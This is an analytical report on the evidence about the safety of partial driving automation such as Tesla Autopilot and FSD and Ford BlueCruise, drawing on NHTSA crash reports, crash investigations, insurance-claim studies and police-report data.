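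The order covers only crashes with automation engaged, so the data include no crashes of the same cars driven by hand. Even with mileage figures, researchers would need a comparison group from another source to tell whether a system prevents crashes, and that comparison would raise the problems of severity, road class and car age described earlier.

Some people try to judge safety without mileage data by looking at the severity of the reported crashes, but the result depends on which other crashes they are compared with. The first release listed six deaths in 392 crashes, and Tesla's 236 crashes in July 2026 included four fatal ones. Both come to between 1.5% and 1.7%. About 0.6% of police-reported crashes nationally are fatal, so crashes under partial automation appear almost three times as deadly. But the order leaves out most minor crashes. About 3% of the roughly 1.1 million US crashes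 a year with an airbag deployment are fatal, and compared with those, crashes under partial automation appear only half as deadly.

Neither comparison would be strong evidence about safety even if the thresholds matched exactly. Suppose drivers have 100 minor crashes and 10 severe ones, and a system prevents half the minor ones and none of the severe ones. The severe share rises from 9% to 17%, although the system has harmed nobody. Tesla's reports are especially unsuited to this analysis because they list the severity of most crashes as "Unknown".

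In a presentation on 1,493 crashes under Level 4 and 5 systems, NHTSA analyst Espeland (2026) describes what kinds of crashes occurred and states that "no safety claims are being made."

### Dividing Tesla's reports by its miles

Because Tesla publishes its FSD mileage, outsiders can estimate a crash rate from the federal reports and compare it with Tesla's own. Motorhead counts 950 Tesla crashes with an airbag deployment from January to September 2026, 536 on highways and 414 elsewhere.

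The mileage for those months is an estimate. Tesla's running total of FSD miles rose from 8.2 billion in February to 10 billion in the spring. If that took two to three months, drivers were covering 0.6 to 0.9 billion miles a month. At 0.7 billion a month, the nine months come to 6.3 billion miles. The table compares this with 2025. The mileage for 2025 is more certain, assuming the twelve months in Tesla's February 2026 report roughly match the calendar year.

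| Crashes counted | Period | Crashes | FSD miles | Million miles per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal reports with an airbag deployment, Autopilot and FSD | January–September 2026 | 950 | About 6.3 billion | 6.6 |
| All Tesla's federal reports, Autopilot and FSD | 2025 | 1,043 | 4.4 billion | 4.2 |
| Tesla's own count of major collisions, FSD only | About 2025 | 830 | 4.4 billion | 5.3 |

The first row ranges from 5.7 to 8.5 million miles per crash, depending on how fast mileage grew. Tesla's own figure was 5.5 million in July 2026. The rate from the federal reports is therefore at least as good as the one Tesla advertises.

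This is surprising because several differences should make the federal rate look worse. The reports include Autopilot crashes, but the mileage excludes Autopilot miles. The federal window is 30 seconds, compared with Tesla's five. The count may also include some crashes in which only the other vehicle's airbag deployed, since those may have to be reported too.

Other differences have the opposite effect. Tesla counts a collision as major if a seat-belt pretensioner fires, even without an airbag, but that alone doesn't trigger a federal report. Tesla's mileage includes driving in Canada and possibly other countries, while the order covers only US crashes. Reports for August and September were probably still arriving when Motorhead counted them in November. Some airbag deployments may also be missing from the relevant field.

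The federal count for 2025 appears to be missing crashes. Subtracting Tesla's 830 FSD collisions from its 1,043 reports leaves 213 to cover Autopilot crashes, crashes more than five seconds after the system switched off, injury crashes without an airbag deployment and, until June, tow-aways. At Tesla's last published Autopilot rate, two billion Autopilot miles would produce more than 300 airbag crashes. Tesla doesn't publish its yearly Autopilot mileage, but two billion does not seem high for a system that was standard on its cars for years.

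Collisions that triggered only seatbelt pretensioners and crashes in Canada might explain the gap. Tesla may also have failed to file some required reports, and NHTSA has been investigating how the company reports its crashes. The totals don't show which of these explanations is right.

The federal reports are some evidence that Tesla isn't leaving large numbers of FSD crashes out of its safety report while reporting them to NHTSA. If it were, the federal count should be far higher than Tesla's own, and it isn't. This is only a partial check, because both counts start mainly from the same alerts. A crash that triggered no alert could be missing from both, unless Tesla heard about it from the police, a lawyer or the press.

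The same cross-check casts doubt on how fast airbag crashes are rising. Motorhead reports that they grew by 160% on highways and 186% elsewhere compared with the first nine months of 2025, and argues that crashes are growing faster than miles. Those percentages imply about 350 airbag crashes for Autopilot and FSD combined in the earlier period. But Tesla's European submission lists 382 from January to October 2025 for FSD alone, counting only cars with its newest hardware. Tesla's safety report, which covers all FSD cars, lists more than twice as many for the year.

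The 2025 baseline therefore looks too low, even allowing for pretensioners, Canada and the extra month. NHTSA introduced a new report form in June 2025, and part of the apparent surge could come from more complete airbag entries since then. Crashes per mile may still have risen, but these counts aren't enough to show that they did.

### Fatal crashes

The federal reports also allow an estimate of the fatality rate that Tesla doesn't publish, but a very uncertain one.

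Tesla reported four fatal crashes for July 2026, which killed at least seven people. At 0.7 billion FSD miles a month, that is one fatal crash per 175 million miles. The US average is one per 91 million, so the rate ratio is 0.52. With only four crashes, the 95% confidence interval runs from one per 68 million miles to one per 640 million. The ratio could therefore be anywhere from 0.14, a large benefit, to 1.3, a moderate harm. One more fatal crash would have raised the estimated ratio by a quarter.

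That interval accounts only for chance. Lambert chose July because it was a record month, and a month chosen for its high count tends to overstate the usual rate. Counting Autopilot crashes but not Autopilot miles also overstates the rate. On the other hand, Tesla's alerts miss some fatal crashes, and if a victim dies days later, the company has to update its report only if it learns of the death. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported that the search for matches had identified three other fatal crashes.

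Adding up deaths from the file is less accurate than counting fatal crashes, because each report records only the most severe injury. 凤凰网's *4起致命事故、至少7人丧生！特斯拉辅助驾驶单月236起事故创纪录* (2026), which summarizes Lambert's article, notes that three people died in the Maryland crash and two in a Minnesota crash, but each report shows one death. It also relays Electrek's argument that Tesla's own safety comparisons therefore start from too low a figure. The argument doesn't apply to the FSD safety report, which counts collisions, not deaths.

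The national average is also a poor benchmark for deaths. It includes motorcycles, older cars and people who weren't wearing seat belts, so even a new Tesla driven by hand should have a much lower rate of deaths among its own occupants. Another mismatch makes FSD look worse, because the national figure is a count of crashes, while Tesla's reports are a count of vehicles. There is one fatal crash every 91 million miles nationally, but each involves about 1.5 vehicles, so the average vehicle is involved in one every 61 million miles.

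More driving will reduce the role of chance. If FSD's true rate is one fatal crash per 180 million miles, it would take about 18 billion miles to record 100 of them, or a little over two years at 0.7 billion miles a month. A hundred crashes would be enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%, but the rate would still have to be compared with something. The most useful comparison would be the rate of fatal crashes in recent Teslas driven by hand on the same classes of road, and the order does not require Tesla to report those crashes.

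## What investigators found in individual crashes

Investigators can often explain why the supervising driver failed to prevent a crash, which can't be learned from a crash count. They get the car's video and data logs, which record what was ahead, whether the system was on, and whether the driver braked or steered.

### NHTSA's review of 956 Autopilot crashes

Most of this evidence comes from NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot, which ran from 2021 to April 2024. The agency opened it after Teslas on Autopilot hit vehicles at emergency scenes. In the crashes with video, drivers could have seen the scene an average of 8 seconds before impact, according to Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. agency upgrades Tesla Autopilot safety probe, step before possible recall*. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than one second before impact. Tesla still attributes such crashes to Autopilot because it counts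 any crash in which the system turned off within five seconds before impact.

NHTSA then widened its review to 956 crashes up to August 2023 in which Autopilot was initially alleged to be in use. It studied 446 of them in depth, using video, crash recorders and data logs. For the other 510, it relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts, so it was less sure how to classify them. NHTSA sorted the crashes as follows.

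| Type of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Tesla lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver switched off the automatic steering, apparently by accident | 111 | 0 |
| FSD Beta crash | 75 | 1 |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Too little data to judge | 131 | 4 |
| Unrelated, or Autopilot not fully on | 81 | 7 |
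| Other | 37 | 0 |
| Total | 956 | 29 |

NHTSA based its conclusions on the 467 crashes in the first three rows. It set aside the other 489 because they lacked data, were another vehicle's fault, happened without Autopilot or were otherwise unrelated, according to its closing document, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024). Automation could still have contributed to some of those 489, since 75 involved FSD Beta, an early version of FSD.

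Investigation can change a raw count considerably. Seven of the 29 fatal crashes, about a quarter, turned out to be unrelated or to have happened without Autopilot fully on. Investigation also changed the account of the more recent Texas crash, in which a Model 3 hit a house in June 2026 and killed a 76-year-old woman. Early reports, such as The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026), said only that the car was reportedly using driver assistance. It emerged a few weeks later that the driver had overridden the system with the accelerator. Even then, press reports disagreed about whether that system was Autopilot, as Law360 reported, or FSD, as Campbell (2026) reported in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*.

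### Drivers who had time to react

The 211 frontal crashes were by far the deadliest group, killing 14 people and injuring 49. For 109 of them, investigators could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to a driver who was watching the road. It was visible for at least ten seconds in 19 crashes, five to ten in 40, two to five in 42, and less than two in 8. In more than half, the hazard was therefore visible for at least five seconds, long enough for a car at 70 mph to travel over 500 feet.

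Most drivers did little with that time. In 135 crashes with usable data, 82% of drivers either didn't brake or braked less than a second before impact, and 78% either didn't steer or steered equally late. These percentages are limited evidence about drivers in general, because a driver who brakes three seconds earlier usually avoids the crash and never becomes a case. Any collection of crashes will therefore contain mostly late reactions. The visibility times are stronger evidence, because they rule out the explanation that the hazards appeared too suddenly for anyone to respond.

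These drivers had also met Tesla's own requirements for staying engaged. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's warnings did not adequately ensure that drivers paid attention.

In another 111 crashes, the driver had accidentally switched off Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, by turning the wheel hard enough. The cruise control stayed on, so the car kept its speed but no longer held its lane, and a driver who didn't notice could drift off the road. In the group NHTSA studied in depth, 43 of 55 such crashes happened within five seconds of the switch-off. The other 12 may fall outside Tesla's five-second rule and therefore outside its Autopilot crash rate. They are about 5% of the 251 crashes in that group's three main categories, so the rule probably doesn't exclude many crashes of this kind.

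In the third group, the car lost grip while Autopilot was on, typically on a wet road, and usually left its lane almost at once. A driver could do less at that point, and the mistake was more often using Autopilot in those conditions at all, against Tesla's recommendations.

### The December 2023 recall

NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other carmakers' Level 2 systems and called it an industry outlier. The agency thought Autopilot did little to keep drivers engaged but let them use it widely and made them very confident in it. Autopilot resisted the driver's steering and switched Autosteer off if the driver persisted, which can discourage people from taking part in the driving. The other systems NHTSA tested paused lane centering while the driver steered, then resumed it. NHTSA also objected to the name "Autopilot", since other carmakers use more modest words such as "assist".

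On December 12, 2023, Tesla recalled all its cars with any version of Autopilot, about 2 million in the US. The company said the system's controls may be insufficient to prevent drivers from misusing it. The remedy was meant to make warnings more effective and reduce confusion about which functions are on.

When NHTSA closed the investigation on April 25, 2024, it opened another, called a recall query, to assess whether the remedy worked. The 956 crashes can't show whether it did because they all happened before the recall. Tesla's quarterly Autopilot figures can't show this either, because they don't separate crashes that better warnings might prevent from those they couldn't, such as when another car hits the Tesla from behind.

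### Two open investigations of FSD

Inattention explains some FSD crashes less fully. In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating cases in which FSD ran red lights, entered oncoming lanes or broke other traffic laws. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries and no deaths. Most of the incidents come from drivers' complaints, which are allegations until investigators check them.

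Tesla reported six crashes in which a car entered an intersection against a red light and collided with other vehicles. In at least some of them, FSD seems to have stopped completely at the light and then driven on, which a driver would have little reason to expect. Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests a repeatable error. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since dealt with the problem there. Some reports describe FSD changing into an opposing lane with little notice or chance for the driver to intervene.

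NHTSA is therefore asking whether FSD's sudden actions leave a supervising driver enough time to intervene. By December 2025 it had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports from companies and 4 media reports. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asked Tesla to assess for each crash whether an attentive driver could have intervened. NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline for part of Tesla's answer to April 13, 2026. The investigation appears to still be a preliminary evaluation, the first of two stages.

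The other investigation, which began in October 2024, has reached the second stage. It concerns sun glare, fog and airborne dust, which can obscure the view of the cameras FSD relies on. FSD is supposed to detect when its view is degraded and warn the driver. In the nine crashes NHTSA counts, one of them fatal, it gave no warning or gave one only immediately before impact, according to the agency's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). Tesla began developing an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. The update might have affected three of the nine crashes, according to Tesla's analysis.

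NHTSA upgraded this investigation, which now covers about 3.2 million cars, to an engineering analysis on March 18, 2026. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* says this step typically precedes a recall. The count was still nine in July, when NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until August 12 to answer 24 further requests.

That letter suggests that the drivers may not have known that the conditions had impaired FSD, or that they needed to act. A driver can see glare without knowing that it impairs the cameras. NHTSA asked why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. It also asked about public statements that could encourage misuse. When a user asked whether he could text while using FSD, for example, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic,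 yes".

Nine poor-visibility crashes are few compared with the 830 major collisions Tesla counted with FSD in about a year. The true number of poor-visibility crashes is probably higher, since Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labeling kept it from identifying them uniformly. But unless it is much higher, poor visibility accounts for only a small share of FSD's crashes.

### Two fatal crashes with Ford's BlueCruise

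Supervision also fails in other makers' cars, including those that watch the driver's eyes. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, examined two crashes from early 2024 that killed three people in total. In each, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stationary car on a highway at night. Neither the driver nor the car braked or steered away, according to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

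In San Antonio, Texas, a Ford using BlueCruise hit a Honda that had stopped in the center lane of an interstate. The road was straight and lit, and at 75 mph the Ford driver had a clear line of sight for about 12 seconds. He was looking for a charging station on the car's screen. BlueCruise's camera detected him looking away and triggered warnings 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. In the last five seconds he glanced at the road three times, for a total of no more than 0.4 seconds according to one passage of the NTSB report and about one second according to another.

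The driver monitor still rated him as attentive throughout those five seconds, with medium to high confidence. It warned drivers only after they had looked away for five continuous seconds, and a glance at the road of just 0.2 seconds reset the timer. In principle, a driver could look away about 96% of the time without triggering a warning.

In Philadelphia, the Ford driver was impaired by alcohol, probably using her phone, and driving about 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. She could have seen the stopped cars for about five seconds before the crash, compared with about eight if she had been driving at the speed limit. The driver monitor could not distinguish a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone held in front of it. Newsday reports that prosecutors charged her with homicide while driving under the influence.

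The NTSB blamed both crashes mainly on the drivers' failure to respond, which it linked to overreliance on the automation. It also criticised Ford for letting drivers switch off AEB and set cruising speeds up to 20 mph over the limit. AEB was unlikely to help in either crash, because it probably could not handle approaching a stationary car at highway speed in the dark. The board recommended that regulators require better driver monitors, and that Ford's monitors add up short glances away from the road instead of resetting each time the driver looks ahead.

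The investigation also supports the suspicion that carmakers without good crash alerts miss many crashes. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when the driver posted about it on an owners' forum that Ford staff monitor. From July 2021 to December 2025, Ford reported 35 Level 2 crashes to NHTSA. The records list data sent by the car as a source for only two of them, and according to the description of one of those, the driver told Ford.

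### The limits of a collection of crashes

Detailed investigations are good at showing that a failure exists and recurs. In the 2016 Florida crash, NHTSA found that the truck should have been visible for at least seven seconds. Fortune (2022) reports that in Delray Beach, Florida, in 2019, neither the driver nor Autopilot braked for a tractor-trailer crossing the car's path. In July 2023, a Model Y on Autopilot hit the side of a turning tractor-trailer in Warrenton, Virginia, and an attentive driver would also have had time to avoid that crash. Three similar deaths over seven years point to a persistent weakness that people can recognize and try to fix without mileage data.

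Crash investigations can't show how often such failures happen, because they don't include the crashes that drivers prevented. Suppose a system makes 1,000 dangerous errors. If drivers correct 990 of them in time, investigators receive ten crashes, and if drivers correct only 900, investigators receive 100. The driver failed in every one of those crashes, so reading the cases can't distinguish good supervision from supervision that fails ten times as often.

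Even changes within the file are hard to interpret. Frontal crashes fell from 32% of the cases NHTSA studied in depth to 13% of the later ones. Autopilot or its drivers may have improved, or the new reporting system that supplied the later cases may have brought in more crashes of other kinds.

Investigation records also omit crashes that the automation prevented. If lane centering keeps a car on the road while its driver looks at a phone, nobody investigates. Judging whether partial automation improves safety requires comparing the crashes it prevents with the ones it causes.

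The cases also don't show what would have happened with manual driving. NHTSA asked whether an attentive driver could have avoided each crash, which is the right question for a system that requires attention. But people driving manually also text, drink and run into stopped cars. The Philadelphia driver might have stayed off her phone without BlueCruise, as the NTSB's account of overreliance implies, or she might have crashed anyway. In both Ford crashes, the driver of a car ahead had just swerved around the stationary vehicles. One avoided a crash, while the other lost control and hit the roadside barriers.

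In a July 2026 letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for its monthly mileage under FSD, Autopilot and manual driving. The agency could use those figures to estimate how often FSD crashes in poor visibility. However, it asked only for crashes with FSD engaged, so it won't learn from this request how often the same cars crash in glare or fog when people drive them manually.

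## Insurance claims for cars with and without partial automation

Insurance claims cover crashes whether or not the car was steering itself, and they don't depend on an alert from the carmaker. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), an affiliate of IIHS, collects claims from companies that insure 85% of US private passenger vehicles, according to IIHS. HLDI has used these claims to compare cars with partial automation to similar cars without it.

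HLDI's most informative studies cover Nissan Rogues and BMWs. In both, cars with automatic emergency braking (AEB) had fewer claims than cars without it, but HLDI detected no further reduction in cars that also had partial automation. Claims from crashes on other roads could hide a large benefit on highways, although the results are often taken to mean that partial automation doesn't prevent crashes.

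### How HLDI compares cars

HLDI measures claim frequency, the number of claims per insured vehicle year. It analyzes each type of insurance coverage separately because different types of crashes lead to different types of claims.

| Coverage | What it pays for |
|---|---|
| Property damage liability | Damage an at-fault driver causes to other people's vehicles and property |
| Collision | Damage to the at-fault driver's own car |
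| Bodily injury liability | Injuries an at-fault driver causes to people outside the car |
| Medical payments or personal injury protection, depending on the state | Injuries to people in the insured car |

A driver who hits the car ahead will usually cause a property damage claim, but one who slides into a ditch may cause only a collision claim.

A car's identification number often doesn't show which options the buyer chose, so HLDI asks the carmaker. For HLDI's *2013–17 BMW collision avoidance features* (2021), BMW listed every car that had at least one of the features studied. HLDI compared these cars with other cars of the same series and model year.

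Equipped and unequipped cars can still have different kinds of drivers. HLDI therefore uses regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others fixed. The BMW analysis accounted for the car's other safety features, its model and model year, the driver's age, gender and marital status, and the calendar year, state and local vehicle density.

In this kind of regression, each factor multiplies the expected number of claims. The coefficient for BMW's package with adaptive cruise control was −0.0694 for collision claims. Since exp(−0.0694) = 0.933, cars with the package had 6.7% fewer collision claims than otherwise similar cars without it.

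HLDI counts claims from all driving, so it doesn't need a rule for deciding whether a system was on, and drivers' choices about when to use the system don't bias the result. Claims also include many crashes that nobody reports to the police.

But regression can adjust only for what HLDI records, and the BMW analysis did not include mileage. Mileage matters a great deal. Collision claims per vehicle year were 30% lower in 2020 than in 2019, presumably because people drove less during the pandemic. If people with long highway commutes are more likely to buy partial automation, their extra miles could hide a benefit. People who pay for safety options may also be more careful drivers, which could exaggerate any benefit. HLDI acknowledges that such differences between buyers could remain.

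### BMWs and Minis

The BMW study covers about 8 million insured vehicle years. Cars with Driving Assistant Plus, BMW's partial automation system, make up 2% of that, or about 160,000 vehicle years. The table shows how claim frequency differed from that of cars with none of the listed features, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Each column adds features to those in the previous column.

| Coverage | Collision warning and AEB | With adaptive cruise control | With lane centering (Driving Assistant Plus) |
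|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage liability | −12.8% (−15.8 to −9.6) | −24.7% (−34.8 to −13.0) | −25.0% (−28.8 to −21.0) |
| Collision | −7.0% (−8.9 to −5.1) | −6.7% (−13.6 to +0.7) | −8.6% (−11.2 to −5.9) |
| Bodily injury liability | −18.9% (−26.3 to −10.8) | −25.9% (−48.8 to +7.1) | −31.0% (−39.9 to −20.7) |

All three packages also include lane departure warning, and Driving Assistant Plus adds a warning about crossing traffic at blind exits.

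Cars with partial automation (last column) had a quarter fewer property damage claims and nearly a third fewer injury claims, but cars with everything except lane centering did almost as well. For property damage, the ratio between the last two columns is 0.750 / 0.753 = 0.996, so adding lane centering reduced claims by an estimated 0.4%.

That estimate has a wide margin of error. The intervals below are approximate because they combine the published intervals for the two packages as if the estimates were independent.

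| Coverage | Estimated change from adding lane centering | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage liability | −0.4% | −15% to +16% |
| Collision | −2% | −10% to +6% |
| Bodily injury liability | −7% | −37% to +38% |

The intervals are wide mainly because few BMWs had adaptive cruise control without lane centering. In the first version of the study, these cars accounted for only about 30,000 insured vehicle years, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Benefits from advanced driver assistance systems are growing*. The 2021 update had 35% more data overall.

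Partial automation also includes adaptive cruise control. The cars with both functions had 14% fewer property damage claims than the cars with only collision warning and AEB (0.750 / 0.872 = 0.86). Chance can't easily explain that difference, so it could be a real benefit of partial automation.

A simpler explanation, though, is better automatic emergency braking (AEB). Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, found that BMW fitted a better version of AEB to the cars with adaptive cruise control. This version used both a camera and radar instead of a single sensor, and on some models it worked at all speeds, while the simpler version worked only up to 35 mph. HLDI's comparison can't separate the benefit of the better AEB from that of adaptive cruise control.

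### Nissan Rogues

The Nissan Rogue provides a cleaner test because its AEB was the same with and without ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's partial automation system. HLDI studied Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and found that those with collision warning and AEB had 8% fewer property damage claims than those without them, a statistically significant difference. IIHS reports that neither adaptive cruise control nor ProPILOT Assist brought any additional benefit. Collision claims changed little with any of the equipment.

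Better AEB is therefore the more likely reason for the BMW result. If adaptive cruise control had prevented 14% of property damage claims for BMWs, it should have prevented at least some for Rogues. However, the two carmakers' systems and drivers may differ.

An earlier estimate for the Rogue was much more favorable. HLDI's *Impact of Nissan ProPILOT Assist on insurance losses* (2019) tried to separate the system's effect from the effects of the car's other features. According to InsuranceNewsNet, it associated ProPILOT Assist with 12% fewer property damage claims and 1% fewer collision claims. The 12% would have been a larger effect than AEB's, but it came from much less data than the BMW study had. The benefit disappeared when HLDI repeated the analysis with another model year, so chance is the most obvious explanation.

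### The 2017 study of Tesla Autopilot

HLDI had already tried to measure the effect of Autopilot in 2017, using claims for the Tesla Model S. IIHS's *Reality check* (2018) describes two comparisons.

The first comparison was between cars from 2014 to 2016 that had Tesla's first generation of sensors and cars from 2012 to 2014 that had none. The newer cars had 11% fewer property damage claims and 21% fewer claims for injuries to people outside the car. Claims for injuries to the Teslas' own occupants were 29% to 39% higher, depending on the coverage, and HLDI could not explain why. This comparison tested all the newer cars' features together, including AEB and blind spot warning.

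The second comparison came closer to isolating Autopilot's effect. Tesla enabled the system through a software update in October 2015, so HLDI compared claims for cars with the sensors before and after that date. Collision claims fell by 13%, while claims under the other four coverages did not change.

Keeping cars in their lanes could plausibly reduce collision claims without reducing other claims, since a car that leaves the road may damage only itself. But Autopilot arrived with other features, including Autopark, which could have prevented scrapes in parking lots. The "before" period also lasted only nine months, and AEB was not active for the first two.

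Autopilot was optional, and HLDI also could not tell which owners had bought it. The "after" group therefore included cars that never used it, which would make any effect look smaller.

NHTSA looked at the same software update and claimed that Autosteer cut airbag crashes by almost 40%, but HLDI's data give little support for this. Airbag crashes are only a small share of claims, but they often injure someone, and HLDI found no change in any of the three types of injury claim.

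### How highway use dilutes the effect

HLDI doesn't know whether a system was on when a car crashed, or what type of road the car was on. Any benefit on highways is therefore mixed in with claims from city streets and parking lots. If crashes are spread evenly over freeway miles, the reduction in total claims is:

share of claims that arise on freeways × share of freeway miles with the system on × reduction in crashes while it is on

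Suppose 25% of claims come from freeways, and drivers use the system for 40% of their freeway miles. If the system prevents 40% of crashes while it is on, total claims fall by 0.25 × 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.04, or 4%. The table shows the reduction under other assumptions.

| Claims that arise on freeways | Freeway miles with the system on | Crashes prevented while it is on | Fall in total claims |
|---|---|---|---|
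| 25% | 40% | 40% | 4% |
| 25% | 40% | 80% | 8% |
| 25% | 40% | 100% | 10% |
| 10% | 40% | 40% | 1.6% |

The second row corresponds to Tesla's 2024 claim that driving with Autopilot was five times safer than driving a Tesla without it. A system that good would reduce an owner's claims by only 8%.

The assumption that 25% of claims arise on freeways is probably too high. Interstates carried 26% of US miles in 2021 but had only 10% of crashes, according to Cicchino. Including other freeways would raise the 10% somewhat. But low-speed incidents in parking lots make up most claims, according to IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026).

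On freeways, steering and speed control could most plausibly prevent rear-end and lane-departure crashes. *ADAS and Automated Driving* (Moore, 2025), a presentation by HLDI's chief insurance operations officer, estimates that such crashes on interstates made up only 6% of all US crashes in 2022. If a system were on for 40% of interstate miles and prevented 40% of these crashes while on, total US crashes would fall by about 1%.

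Dilution can be strong even for a feature like AEB, which works on most roads and is nearly always on. AEB cuts rear-end crashes roughly in half, yet property damage claims fell by only 8% for Rogues and 13% for BMWs.

Dilution also makes the adaptive cruise control explanation for the BMW result less likely. If drivers use adaptive cruise control mostly on freeways, it probably couldn't reduce total property damage claims by 14%, because preventing every crash while it was on would reduce them by only about 10%. AEB works on every trip, so better AEB could more easily have an effect of that size.

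### What the null result rules out

A 4% fall in claims is well within the BMW study's margin of error. For property damage claims, the interval for the effect of adding lane centering runs from a 15% fall to a 16% rise, so it includes the 10% fall that would result if the system prevented every freeway crash while it was on. For collision claims, a 10% fall is right at the edge of the interval.

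The study can't rule out considerable harm either. Under the same assumptions, a system that made freeway driving 50% more dangerous while it was on would raise total claims by 5%, which is within both intervals. The claims data therefore don't show either that partial automation is useless or that it is harmless.

The data make a large effect on all driving unlikely. If adding lane centering to a BMW had cut or raised property damage claims by 20%, HLDI would probably have detected the change. Someone choosing a car can reasonably conclude that a highway system of that generation would not greatly change their chance of making a claim.

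David Harkey, the president of IIHS, goes further and calls partial automation "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats". The claims studies alone don't justify that comparison, because their results are consistent both with a system that has no effect on crashes and with one that prevents a large share of highway crashes. Harkey also relied on a study of police-reported crashes involving the same Nissans and BMWs, which analyzed highway crashes separately.

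A highway benefit might also appear in the average cost of a claim, because fast crashes cost more and preventing them should lower the average. In HLDI's BMW data, the average property damage claim was 4.5% lower for cars with Driving Assistant Plus, which includes lane centering, than for cars with none of the features. It was 9.4% lower for cars with every feature except lane centering. If lane centering prevented fast crashes, the first reduction should be the larger one, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

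More data would help, but judging by the precision of HLDI's estimate for Driving Assistant Plus, detecting a 4% effect would take roughly a million insured vehicle years in each group, about six times as many as that package had. With that much data, small differences in mileage or in who buys the system could affect the result as much as chance. For example, if owners with partial automation drove 4% more miles, the extra driving could cancel out a 4% benefit.

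### Claims data on newer systems

The cars in the Nissan and BMW studies date from 2013 to 2019, and newer systems may perform better. Moore lists other HLDI analyses, including studies of Super Cruise on the 2018–20 Cadillac CT6, Traffic Jam Assist on 2017 Audis and several generations of Subaru's EyeSight. IIHS has described HLDI's findings on partial automation as mixed.

HLDI has also compared the 2019 Tesla Model 3 with other midsize luxury cars of the same year. It narrowed the comparison first to cars in a similar price range, then to those with standard AEB, and finally to those that couldn't be bought with automatic steering assistance. These steps remove some differences between the cars, but the comparison is still between Teslas and other makes, so it can't separate the effect of Autopilot from the effects of electric power, rapid acceleration or the kind of people who buy Teslas.

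HLDI's more recent work on Mazdas from 2015 to 2023 shows how much crash avoidance features can achieve without lane centering. Cars with only collision warning and AEB had 13% fewer property damage claims than cars without them. Cars with the most complete package had 39% fewer, according to IIHS. That package included adaptive cruise control, but the largest additional gains came with pedestrian detection and with automatic braking in reverse.

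The Mazda results also illustrate a problem with crediting a car's lower claim frequency to its latest feature. The larger packages generally contained better versions of the older features (HLDI, 2025). A carmaker that adds partial automation to a new model may improve its AEB at the same time, as BMW did on its better-equipped cars.

HLDI's method should work much better for FSD than for highway systems, because FSD is usable on nearly all roads. If owners used FSD for the driving that would otherwise produce half their claims, and it prevented half of those claims, their total claims would fall by 25%. HLDI used 160,000 vehicle years of data to estimate the reduction in property damage claims for Driving Assistant Plus to within about 4 percentage points. With a similar amount of data, a 25% effect would be obvious.

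HLDI would need Tesla to identify which cars had FSD and when, which HLDI didn't know for Autopilot in 2017. Even among Teslas with the same hardware, people who choose FSD may differ from those who don't. Following the same owners before and after they got FSD could reduce this problem, provided their mileage was also known.

### What insurers charge for FSD miles

Some insurers are willing to charge less for driving with FSD. In January 2026, the US insurer Lemonade announced that it would charge Tesla owners about half as much per mile driven with FSD engaged as per mile they drive themselves.

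Such a discount doesn't show that FSD halves crashes, though it deserves more weight than an advertisement because the insurer has money at stake. An insurer only needs to predict what a mile will cost, whether that cost is low because of FSD or because the mile is on a highway in good weather. In Tesla's 2025 data, the roads where people used FSD would have made airbag crashes 22% less frequent per mile even if FSD had no effect. An insurer could therefore profit while offering a discount of about that size even if FSD prevented no crashes.

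The rest of Lemonade's discount could reflect a safety benefit, more careful owners or an attempt to win customers. An insurer that doesn't yet have enough claims of its own might also base the price on Tesla's crash rates, in which case the price would add no independent evidence.

Claims data would be much more informative than the price. An insurer that receives mileage from the car could publish the number of claims and miles driven with FSD on and off for each class of road. Tesla is well placed to do this because it sells insurance and can match claims to its own driving records.

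## Police-reported crashes of cars with and without partial automation

Insurance claims mix highway crashes with scrapes in parking lots. Police reports record where and how each crash happened, so researchers can pick out the crashes that partial automation might prevent. But the reports don't show whether the system was on, and limiting the count to highways leaves few crashes.

### Nissans and BMWs on highways

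Cicchino, who heads research at IIHS, studied the Nissan Rogues (model years 2017 to 2019) and the BMWs and Minis (model years 2013 to 2017) from HLDI's claims analyses. The carmakers listed each car's equipment by vehicle identification number, and she matched those numbers to police reports from 17 states between 2013 and 2022.

She counted rear-end crashes, in which the study car hit the vehicle ahead, and lane-departure crashes, in which it ran off the road, hit a fixed object or sideswiped a car traveling in the same direction. Better speed control might prevent the rear-end crashes. Lane centering is supposed to prevent unintentional drifting, so she excluded lane-departure crashes in which a car was changing lanes, merging or turning. She then used the crash locations to select crashes on interstates, freeways and other limited-access roads, called highways below.

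HLDI estimated the cars' mileage from odometer readings that Carfax had collected at services, inspections and sales. These readings give each group's total miles but not which roads people drove on.

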